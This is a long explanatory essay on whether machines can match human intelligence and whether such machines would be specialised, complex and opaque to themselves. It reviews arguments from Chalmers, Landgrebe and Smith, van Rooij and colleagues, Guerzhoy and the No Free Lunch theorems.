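# Whether human-equivalent AI is possible, and whether it would be as specialised, complex and opaque to itself as the human brain

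## The claims and the terms they use

Human-equivalent AI is a machine that can perform human cognitive tasks about as well as people can. It could follow an argument, learn an unfamiliar job, plan a trip and notice when a friend is joking. The definition concerns only performance, so the machine need not be conscious or resemble a brain inside. Researchers have argued about whether machines can match people since at least 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing asked whether one could pass for a person in a written conversation. They also disagree about what such a machine would be like inside. The human brain is often described as a collection of special-purpose parts, too complicated for any simple theory, whose workings are hidden from the person it belongs to. Some people who accept that a machine could equal the brain expect it to share these traits.

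That expectation runs together four claims:

1. A machine can match a human mind.
2. Its intelligence will be domain-specific. It will consist of abilities that each work for one kind of problem, such as faces or grammar, and do not carry over to others.
3. Its workings will be complex, with no short theory behind them.
4. It will be opaque, even to itself: its behaviour will be open to view, but neither outside observers nor the machine will be able to explain what produces it.

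People often add a conclusion, that such a machine could not readily improve itself, because it would not know what to change.

### Who makes which claim

Different people usually make these four claims, and no school of thought holds them all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that AI may destroy humanity, defend the possibility of matching the mind in *Isn’t there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, a page of the online companion to their 2025 book. They argue that brains are enormously complicated machines whose parts people can study. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that evolution tuned people for a narrow range of survival skills and that AI should specialise too. Yann LeCun, a co-author of that paper and a pioneer of neural networks, also accepts that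 AI could match the human mind. He called humans "highly specialized" in a talk on the subject, described in Columbia Engineering's *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, held that no short theory of intelligence exists. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky wrote that the power of intelligence comes from diversity, "not from any single, perfect principle". This view grew partly out of work with a colleague, Seymour Papert, on making a robot see. *Examining the Society of Mind* recounts that they found no method that worked well by itself. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape from vision alone, without knowledge of which objects were likely to be there.

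The economist Friedrich Hayek is the usual authority on the mind's opacity to itself. The blog post *but our brain can’t understand the picture* (2020) quotes his book *The Sensory Order* (1952), which calls the idea of the mind explaining itself "a logical contradiction". Hayek was writing about human minds, but a commenter on *The first AI probably won’t be very smart*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, applied the idea to machines and suspected that any true AI would have to be a black box. In the 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski compared self-improvement to operating on one's own brain to become a better brain surgeon.

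### Neurons, networks and benchmarks

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out a pulse when those signals are strong enough. Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, hundreds of trillions of synapses.

An artificial neural network borrows the outline of this arrangement and drops most of the biology. It is a calculation that a computer carries out on numbers. Its units, which engineers also call neurons, stand in layers: an input layer, an output layer, and one or more hidden layers between them. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function *f*:

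output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Here the *x*'s are the incoming numbers, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is the constant. A common choice of *f* turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Take a unit that receives 2 and 3, with weights 0.5 and −0.2 and a constant of zero. It passes on 0.4. Change the second weight to −0.5 and it passes on nothing. In a large network there are billions of such numbers, and together they determine what the network does. (Engineers usually count the constants among the weights.)

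Training is the procedure that sets them. A computer feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss *L*. Working backwards from the output layer, it calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, a method called backpropagation. Then it nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

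where η is a small step size. Repeated over a vast number of examples, these nudges turn a useless network into a capable one. There is nothing mysterious about the procedure. Beginners often program it for themselves, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out. But nobody chooses the individual weights, and nobody needs to know what any of them is for.

A large language model, or LLM, is a very large neural network that engineers train on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. To continue "the capital of France is" correctly, a model needs a fact about the world as well as some grammar. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, which produces systems like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

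Researchers use benchmarks to compare such systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, such as five hundred exam questions with an answer key. A score measures performance on those tasks, but does not by itself show how the system would perform on other tasks or how it arrived at its answers.

### Why the claims come apart

An LLM is general but opaque. The same model can translate a letter, write a program and explain a tax rule, but its makers cannot describe in detail how it does so. "We do not understand why we were successful," says Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist, in an article on human-level AI by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was specialised but transparent. It could only play chess, and its programmers knew how it played.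 It searched through possible sequences of moves and scored the resulting positions by criteria people had built in.

Complexity and opacity are easier to confuse, since one often causes the other. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) treats complexity as a possible major contributor to opacity, which implies that the two are distinct. An airliner is complex, with a huge number of parts and no short description, but it isn't opaque to its manufacturer, which has drawings for all of them. A different LessWrong commenter on the 2014 post gave the opposite example, the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A few lines of instructions give a complete solution for any number of discs, but with 64 discs it takes 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, or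 about 18 billion billion, which is too many for anyone to follow.

The claim that intelligence has no short theory could mean that no short recipe produces it, or that no short description explains the finished mind. The distinction matters for neural networks, because the training procedure fits on a page while the trained network may contain billions of numbers. (Writers on AI forecasting discuss a closely related question as the "intelligibility of intelligence".) Modern AI is already strong evidence that a short recipe can produce a great deal of ability, but much weaker evidence that anyone could summarise the result.

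### Three meanings of "general"

"General" in its most demanding sense means universal. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter described universal intelligence as the ability to do well across all computable environments, meaning every situation whose rules a computer program could carry out. Almost all of these would look like noise to a person, and Goldfeder and colleagues say that humans do not meet the standard. When LeCun called general intelligence nonsense, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing it with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*.

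More often the word means roughly as broad as a human. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI, the industry's usual name for its goal) at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides that standard into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Breadth in this sense is separate from level of skill. In a September 2026 article for Scientific American, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first LLMs, which were general but barely articulate.

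"General" can also describe how a mind is built. A module is a part of a mind or network that handles one domain and can work or fail largely on its own, and a mind is general in this third sense if it does not consist of modules. Musser notes that brain damage can take away a person's words but leave the ability to do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so language in people looks like a module by this test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser that LLMs have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. A mind can therefore have broad abilities and still be built from modules, so Hendrycks and colleagues do not contradict themselves when they describe human cognition as a complex architecture of many distinct abilities and, in the same passage, call it the only existing example of general intelligence.

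These distinctions narrow what the specialisation claim can mean. A human-equivalent machine is by definition as broad as a human, so the claim can't be that it would lack that breadth. It could mean that the machine would fall short of universality, but people do too, and this wouldn't distinguish one machine from another. A more substantive claim is that the machine's broad performance will come from separate mechanisms for separate domains. The psychologist Alison Gopnik's view is close to this. Santa Fe Institute's *Transmission Versus Truth*, the announcement of a public lecture, gives her position that there are only multiple intelligences, each with its own trade-offs. For instance, a child's wide-ranging exploration conflicts with the adult task of gathering resources.

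### Three meanings of "opaque"

*Deep opacity and AI* (Müller 2025) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition of opacity. In paraphrase, a process is opaque to an agent X at a time *t* if X does not know, at *t*, everything about the process that matters for understanding it. Most confusion about opacity comes from not specifying the agent and the time.

A system described as opaque is usually opaque to an outsider, though outsiders differ in how much they can find out. When a bank's software refuses someone a credit card, the applicant may have no idea why, while the bank could find out if it chose. Müller calls this shallow opacity. If the bank's own analysts cannot tell either, Müller calls it standard, or black-box, opacity.

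A system can also be opaque to itself, whether or not it is opaque to outside observers. Engineers understand a pocket calculator completely, but the calculator contains no account of its own workings. Conversely, a person can report a private train of thought that no brain scanner could yet read in full. An AI system might come to understand itself as an outsider would, by opening the file that holds its weights and running experiments on a copy. It would then have self-knowledge without introspection, in which a system reports on its internal states through some direct access to them.

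Calling a system opaque also leaves open how long it will stay that way. It may be opaque only for now, or it may be opaque in principle, so that no amount of research would help. Müller calls the second kind deep opacity, and Hayek's claim was of this kind. According to *Beyond Complexity* (2011), Hayek thought that the mind could never fully explain itself, but that an "explanation of the principle" was still possible for complex phenomena. Someone might know how minds work in general but never be able to trace a particular thought.

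Trained networks show why the distinction matters. Anyone who has the weights can write down the entire formula and check every multiplication, so *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) allows that deep networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense. But people still lack an interpretation that would let them see how the parts contribute to the output. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) goes further and holds that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice, partly because they form their own models of the patterns in their data. That reason seems insufficient, because a claim of opacity in principle needs an argument that the obstacle is permanent. It shows that nobody designed the network's inner workings, but people have come to understand many things that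 nobody designed, such as the circulation of the blood.

### Reasoning from a single example

The brain enters all these arguments because it is the one agreed example of human-level intelligence. This single example strongly supports the claim that human-equivalent AI is possible, since it proves that some arrangement of matter can have that level of intelligence. It is much less useful for showing what such intelligence requires. Brains are modular to some degree, complex, poorly understood by the people who have them, wet and warm. All of these features accompany human intelligence in every known case, so we cannot tell from those cases alone which features are necessary and which are incidental.

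Flight is the standard comparison. *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* lists what a bird's wing has and an aeroplane's lacks: feathers, a fold in the middle and the ability to flap. Aeroplanes kept the wing itself and the lift it generates. Before aeroplanes existed, a careful observer of birds could not easily have predicted which features they would share.

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo responds to people who thought advanced AI must be far off, arguing that the brain's complexity is "almost zero evidence" that such AI will be hard to build. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain were enough for human-level ability, Kokotajlo writes, "my brain would still look the way it does". A brain that large would use far more energy and would hardly fit through the birth canal, and the longer childhood needed to train it would increase the risk of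 being eaten. Evolution would therefore favour a small brain packed with instincts and special-purpose machinery, whereas engineers can build a bigger network.

The same reasoning bears on whether complexity is necessary, and Bayes' rule shows how much:

odds after = odds before × P(complex brain | complexity is necessary) ÷ P(complex brain | complexity is not necessary)

If complexity is necessary for human-level intelligence, then an intelligent species is certain to have a complex brain, and the top probability is 1. The size of the update therefore depends on the bottom one, the probability that evolution would have produced a complex brain even if a simple one would have served. If that probability is 95%, someone who began 50% confident that complexity is necessary should move to about 51%. If it is 50%, the same person should move to 67%. These figures are only illustrations, but they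 show that the disagreement is about the bottom probability. Kokotajlo's reasons favour a value close to 1, and so a small update. The update is never quite zero, because a simple human brain would have shown that complexity is unnecessary.

A second example of general intelligence would help more than further reasoning about the human brain, and some researchers think we now have one. Four scholars led by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current LLMs are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, and that people are therefore "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence", a line quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Others are unpersuaded. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, says that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet to learn. If LLMs do count, then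 any feature of the brain that they lack is unnecessary for general intelligence, which might include a language faculty separable from the rest of thought. Features they share with people are harder to interpret, because LLMs learned from human writing and may have picked up those features from it.

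## Arguments that a machine can or cannot match a human mind

The case for human-equivalent AI is older than LLMs and doesn't depend on whether they are generally intelligent, which is disputed. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives two arguments for it, one based on the possibility of copying a brain and the other on the fact that evolution produced brains. Both conclude that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person within centuries, unless something such as a disaster or a ban prevents it. Chalmers numbers the steps of each argument, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong.

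### Copying a brain

The emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they do, the result will be AI.

Chalmers treats the brain as a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body seems to be one, and he sees no reason to think the brain is different. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly the same behaviour. Chalmers thinks people will manage this because a simulation can in principle approximate microscopic physics to any degree of accuracy. The emulation would be human-equivalent AI almost by definition, since a system that behaves much as a person does would perform tasks about as well.

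Each premise has its critics. Chalmers groups the older critics by the premise they reject, and Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, does the same for Greenfield, Heylighen and Plotnitsky, three contributors to a journal symposium on Chalmers's article.

| Critic | Premise rejected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| J. R. Lucas | The brain is a machine | Gödel's theorem shows that people surpass any machine |
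| Roger Penrose | People will be able to emulate it | Thought depends on quantum processes that no algorithm captures |
| Hubert Dreyfus | People will be able to emulate it | Thinking does not consist of applying rules to symbols |
| Arkady Plotnitsky | People will be able to emulate it | No simulation can follow microscopic physics arbitrarily closely |
| Susan Greenfield | Both of the above | The brain does not compute, and talk of swapping its neurons for artificial ones is meaningless in practice |
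| Francis Heylighen | Both of the above | A brain is inseparable from its surroundings |
| John Searle, Ned Block | The result will be AI | A perfect copy of the behaviour might have no mind behind it |

Chalmers answers Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus by arguing that an AI need not be a conventional computer, or a computer at all. If brains use exotic quantum processes, engineers could build devices that use them too. Dreyfus was attacking programs made of hand-written logical rules, and allowed that the brain might be another kind of mechanical system, such as a neural network. AI researchers now build neural networks, so his objection is much weaker against current work.

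In his follow-up to *The Singularity*, Chalmers replies to the symposium's contributors. He argues that if intelligence needs a body, as Heylighen thinks, or a culture, as the psychiatrist Chris Nunn thinks, engineers can put the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. Plotnitsky suspects that the brain is too complex to emulate any time soon. Chalmers allows most of this century for simulating cells and their connections, another century for whatever structure remains, and a third century for bodies and environments. He admits that these are rough guesses, but the date hardly matters to whether a machine can match a mind at all.

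That leaves the possibility that something nonphysical acts on the brain and changes what its neurons do. If so, and if nobody could reproduce that influence, human-level AI might be impossible. Chalmers has some sympathy for the idea that consciousness is nonphysical but sees little evidence that it affects neurons in a way no machine could copy, though he does not regard the matter as entirely settled. Still, a critic who rejects the argument on these grounds has to make the strong claim that brain tissue departs from the physics that governs every other tissue.

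Searle and Block argue that a system could duplicate a person's behaviour and still lack understanding or experience. Their objection concerns consciousness rather than ability. Chalmers disagrees with them, but sets the dispute aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, as the definition of human-equivalent AI also does. Consciousness would affect ability only if some tasks required it, and Greenfield comes close to this view in calling consciousness crucial for values, understanding and wisdom. If some tasks do require it, an unconscious machine would fail at them, and people could observe the failures without first working out what consciousness is.

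The emulation argument strongly supports the claim that a machine can match a human mind, but it gives no reason to think such a machine would differ from a brain. A faithful copy would have all of the brain's complexity, and its modules if it has any. The people running the copy might understand it no better than they understand themselves. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, objected that designing a mind beyond the human level would take complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that brute-force emulation could reach the human level without much theory, and that theory could come later, from experiments on the copy.

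### What evolution's success proves

Chalmers's other argument has two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did that, people can produce AI before long.

Evolution produced intelligence without foresight or intent, whereas engineers can plan and work towards it deliberately. A critic could deny that evolution worked unaided or hold, as Plotnitsky does, that the process was too complex to imitate.

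*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines a further, statistical worry. Intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or it might take so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In either case, anyone able to ask how often intelligence evolves will find that it evolved on their own planet. So the fact that it evolved on ours doesn't seem to show which case we are in.

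How far anyone can answer this depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who exist. Under heads you were certain to land in a low-numbered room, and under tails you had a 1% chance:

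odds of heads to tails = 1 ÷ (10/1000) = 100 to 1

Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. Tails is therefore 100 times as likely as heads before you check your room number. Finding that the number is low favours heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel and the odds are 50–50.

The self-indication assumption completely removes this worry about evolution. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so the assumption multiplies the odds of the easy hypothesis by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if all other evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts the assumption should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the easy one. Many people will take this as a reason to distrust the assumption. The assumption also implies that anyone who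 gives any credence to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one.

Under self-sampling alone, the fact that we evolved is uninformative about how likely intelligence is to evolve, so Shulman and Bostrom look for facts that our existence did not guarantee. One is that octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use, although the last ancestor they shared with us, at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Crows and elephants also evolved their cleverness separately. Human observers were bound to find cleverness in their own line of descent, but not in these others, so the evolution of fairly clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems probably wasn't a fluke. The first nervous system may still have been a lucky accident, since all these animals inherited theirs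 from a common source. The evidence also doesn't show that fairly clever animals are likely to reach the human level, because none of these did.

The timing of evolution gives some evidence about how many improbable steps led to human intelligence. If someone has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and some would normally take days, they will rarely succeed. When they do, the very hard locks all take about the same time, and the time left over is about as long as one of those intervals. Earth had roughly a billion habitable years left when people appeared. If our evolution had involved seven such improbable steps, only 21% of planets that produced intelligence would have done so this early, so many more than seven seems unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one of the steps falls in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Our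 evolution could still have depended on a few extremely improbable steps, though, and the physicist Brandon Carter had used the same late arrival of humans to argue that intelligence is rare.

They conclude that the objection can be answered fully or to a moderate degree, depending on which assumption is right. Chalmers thought the remaining doubts were serious enough to make the evolution argument secondary to the emulation argument. The brain already shows that human-level intelligence is possible, so the objection concerns only how hard it is to find.

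Engineers could not simply rerun evolution either. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. Leaving out evolution's inefficiencies might reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, but they found no good basis for choosing among these figures. The argument therefore relies on engineers finding shortcuts. Backpropagation is one, because it calculates which way to move every weight instead of trying variations and seeing which survive, as natural selection does.

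### Systems too complex to model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. That would take a mathematical model that can predict how the system behaves. They hold that nobody can ever build such a model, because the brain is a complex system. They accept that complex systems, such as turbulent flow, obey the laws of physics, but say their behaviour can't be calculated from those laws. Part of the problem is that averaging over such a system loses information, and that its next state depends on a long history, not just on the last step or two. Landgrebe and Smith compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine, and argue that a machine with the general cognitive ability of a crow is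 also impossible.

William Rapaport, an AI researcher at Smith's university, disputes most of the steps in Landgrebe and Smith's argument. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), he mainly replies that AI researchers don't need to model the brain. They want something functionally equivalent to it, which gives suitable outputs for its inputs. Two programs can sort the same list by different steps, and either will do for someone who just wants the list sorted. Landgrebe and Smith say that they have considered the alternatives to emulation and rejected them, so the disagreement is about whether intelligence is tied to the brain's way of producing it. Rapaport thinks they would have to argue for that tie and that nobody yet knows enough to assert it.

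The demand for prediction also looks too strong. Landgrebe and Smith want a self-driving car to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers are not that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough. Copying a brain wouldn't require exact prediction either. Someone can build a working replica of a pinball machine without being able to predict the path of a single ball, even though the replica's balls won't follow the same paths as the original's. Likewise, an artificial mind would have to behave as some intelligent person might, not as one particular person is about to.

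Rapaport also notes that Landgrebe and Smith often write of "existing" or "known" mathematics, which leaves room for mathematics that nobody has invented yet. They reply that this would take a discovery more far-reaching than calculus. They may be right, but a judgement about the future of mathematics doesn't establish their claim that human-level AI is impossible. They also treat mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for human-level AI, and predicted that conversation machines were doomed to fail. Developers have since built LLMs that converse at length on almost any subject, without modelling anyone's nervous system.

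### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Avi Blizovsky's *Will Human-Level Artificial Intelligence Remain Out of Reach?* (2026), an article in the Israeli science magazine Hayadan, describes a different argument, which the computer scientist Peter Denning makes in the 2026 book *Turing's Error*. Denning thinks that AI researchers have spent more than 75 years on whether machines can imitate human behaviour, when they should have asked whether a computer can acquire the knowledge that human intelligence rests on. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't state it. It comes from having a body, from experience and from growing up in a culture. Denning holds that nobody can fully encode it in a computer, and that larger models and more computing power won't necessarily lead to human-level AI.

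If "encode" means that a person writes the knowledge down as rules, Denning is right that much of it resists encoding. Nobody can list the rules for telling a cat from a small dog in a photograph. But a neural network can encode the difference without such a list, by learning from labelled photographs. Networks began to do this well in 2012 on ImageNet, a large collection of such photographs. Training tends to produce knowledge that the network can use but nobody can state, which is also why trained networks are opaque.

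If "encode" means to hold the knowledge in any possible state of a computer, the claim is much bolder. A cyclist's sense of balance depends on the state of their brain and muscles. Denning would have to explain why no artificial system could have a state that serves the same function, which leads back to the premise that the brain is a machine.

The remaining objection is that a system can't learn what its training data leave out, and text may leave out a good deal of what people learn by using their hands or living among others. That would be a reason to give learning systems cameras, bodies and contact with others. Doing so might make human-equivalent AI slower and more expensive to build, but the objection doesn't show that attempts to build it would fail.

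### The Ingenia theorem

The most technical of the impossibility arguments concerns machine learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a program that behaves like a person could exist. But they say they have proved that nobody can find one by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. They call this result the Ingenia theorem, after a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who, unlike a real engineer, has error-free data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented.

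Her task is a problem called AI-by-Learning. She can draw samples from a distribution *D*, each consisting of a situation *s* and something a human might do in it. The situations are strings of *n* bits, so *n* measures how complicated they are. She must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ is the set of those a human might show in situation *s*. The fraction on the right is the success rate of blind guessing. If there are four possible replies to a remark and a person would give only one of them, guessing scores 25%, and Dr. Ingenia's program has to do slightly better. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as situations become more complicated, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. She doesn't have to succeed every time, only with a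 probability that meets the same lenient standard.

The theorem is that this task is intractable, although it sounds easy. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². When *n* is 100, *n*² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ, a typical growth rate for intractable problems, is about 10³⁰.

The proof links AI-by-Learning to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of samples from a distribution in which every string of *n* bits comes with a label, 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program exists that predicts the label perfectly, or no program of that length beats a coin flip by more than a negligible amount. The task is to decide which is true. This is hard because a perfect program may exist even if there is no quick way to find it. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that the problem is intractable.

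Now suppose that some learning method *M* could solve AI-by-Learning quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run *M* on samples of them.
2. Test the program that comes out on fresh samples.
3. Do this many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. If it clearly beats a coin flip, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.

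When a perfect program exists, *M* will, by assumption, find one that beats chance. When no perfect program exists, *M* will find none that beats chance, because there are none. *M* would therefore answer Perfect-vs-Chance quickly and almost always correctly. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no quick solution, so no such *M* can exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human in casual use but fails under rigorous testing. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because a quick way of making and joining the pieces would be a quick way of making the whole.

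### Bright and dark images

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), found the gap in the assumption about *M*. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof runs that method on the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently and need not involve people. A method might work very well on human behaviour and still fail to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the proof doesn't reach its contradiction.

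He illustrates the mistake with greyscale images whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). An image counts as bright if its average pixel value is above 128 and dark if it is below. This rule is trivial to learn from examples, because a learner can average the pixels of each image and look for a cut-off. If the dark examples average 40, 90 and 120 and the bright ones 135 and 180, any cut-off between 120 and 135 fits them all, and a few more examples will narrow the range.

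If "images" replaces "situations" and "bright or dark" replaces "behaviours", the same proof implies that nobody can learn to tell bright images from dark ones. Suppose that *M* quickly learns to do this. One could then run *M* on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, keep the best program, and check whether it beats a coin flip. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, the proof concludes that *M* can't exist. But a learner that averages pixels is a perfectly good *M* for brightness. The mistake is to expect *M* to work on the Perfect-vs-Chance samples when it was only assumed to learn brightness. The pixel-averaging learner would do no better than guessing on strings whose labels follow some intricate hidden program.

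Requiring *M* to work on every distribution could rescue the theorem, and the appendix of the original paper does state this requirement. The proof is then valid, but it shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. "AI-by-Learning" is also no longer a suitable name for the problem, because human behaviour is one highly structured distribution among many. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the scenes they respond to have the regularities of natural images. A learner whose inductive bias (the assumptions that make it prefer some generalisations over others) suits that structure can succeed where other learners would fail. Guerzhoy credits the early success on ImageNet to a network design whose bias suited photographs.

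Finding unlearnable human behaviour in cryptography would not repair the proof, because failing to predict that behaviour would not put a machine below the human level. Cryptography is meant to produce data without usable patterns. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes a result about cryptographic pseudorandom generators, which are programs whose output looks random. An efficient model that does at least as well as treating their output as pure chance must itself be practically the same as pure chance. People can produce data like these by enciphering messages with pencil and paper. But another person without the key couldn't predict the output either, and a machine with the key could compute it.

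Even if the theorem were repaired, it would be about imitating humans, because Dr. Ingenia's program has to do what a human might do in each situation. A human-equivalent machine only has to perform as well as a human. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov without having to reproduce his moves.

Guerzhoy's reply invalidates the proof that learning human behaviour is intractable, but it doesn't show that learning it is tractable. Nobody has described the distribution of human behaviour precisely enough to prove either. Even if the right inductive biases exist, people might never find them. Guerzhoy also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI is inevitable. For now, people can only find out how much a machine can learn from human data by training systems and testing them.

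## Mathematical arguments about whether any intelligence is general

No method can learn everything, but one method might still learn a great deal. The No Free Lunch theorem seems a more serious obstacle to general intelligence, because it appears to imply that no learner is better overall than any other. Goldfeder and colleagues use it to argue that AI should specialise.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

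David Wolpert published the best-known version of the no free lunch theorem in 1996. It covers learners that see some labelled examples and then predict the labels of cases they haven't seen. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, state that with yes/no labels, every learner gets exactly 50% of the unseen cases right, averaged over all possible problems. On that average, a state-of-the-art neural network does no better than a coin flip, or than a learner that always predicts the opposite of the network's prediction.

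A small example shows why. Suppose mushrooms differ in only three ways: each is red or brown, spotted or plain, and tall or short. That makes eight kinds. Label a kind 1 if it is poisonous and 0 if it is safe. A forager knows the labels of five kinds, all of them 0, and has to guess the other three. Those three can have eight sets of labels: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. If the forager guesses 000, one of the eight makes all three guesses right, three make two right, three make one right, and one makes none right. If all eight are equally likely, the average is

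(3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 8 = 1.5 correct out of 3

Guessing 111 also averages 1.5, and so does any other rule, because each unseen kind is safe in four of the eight cases and poisonous in the other four. Knowing about the five safe kinds therefore doesn't help.

Now drop the assumption that all eight are equally likely. Suppose instead that 000 has a probability of one half, and the other seven share the remaining half equally, at 1/14 each. Guessing 000 now averages

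3 × 1/2 + (2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) × 1/14 ≈ 2.14 correct out of 3

while guessing 111 averages about 0.86. The forager who expects the pattern to continue has a large advantage, and the theorem no longer applies.

Scientists behave as though they reject the equal-likelihood assumption too. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) illustrates this with cross-validation, the common practice of holding back some of the data, testing several learning methods on it and keeping the one that predicts best. Anti-cross-validation would mean keeping the one that predicts worst. If all labellings were equally likely, we should expect both policies to do equally well on new cases. But it is hard to imagine a scientist keeping the worst method, so scientists must be assuming, usually without saying so, that some labellings are more likely than others.

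Another version of the theorem involves no averaging. For every learner, there is some task on which it will probably do badly and another learner would do perfectly. This is true whatever the world is like, but nobody may ever meet that task.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) argues that the valid lesson of the theorems is that any procedure that learns from data alone must have an inductive bias. That doesn't make all learning methods equally unjustified, because many of them let the user supply the assumptions. Someone who fits a straight line to measurements, for example, has assumed that the relationship is straight, and the method can then be judged by how well it does if that is so. The theorems rule out a learner that is general in the sense of needing no assumptions, but they leave open how many domains a single set of assumptions can serve.

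### One bias for many domains

The usual reply to the No Free Lunch theorems is that the world has patterns. *what are the no free lunch theorems*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a general AI only has to do well in our universe and can do badly in universes without the same patterns.

Goldblum and colleagues make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. A very short program can output a million zeros, but the shortest program that outputs a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to more or less list them. Most strings are like the coin tosses, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. At most about one in 500,000 strings of a given length has a program that is 20 or more bits shorter than the string itself. Treating all data as equally likely therefore means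 assuming that the data almost certainly have no pattern. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets far below the size that random labels would need, which shows that real data do have patterns.

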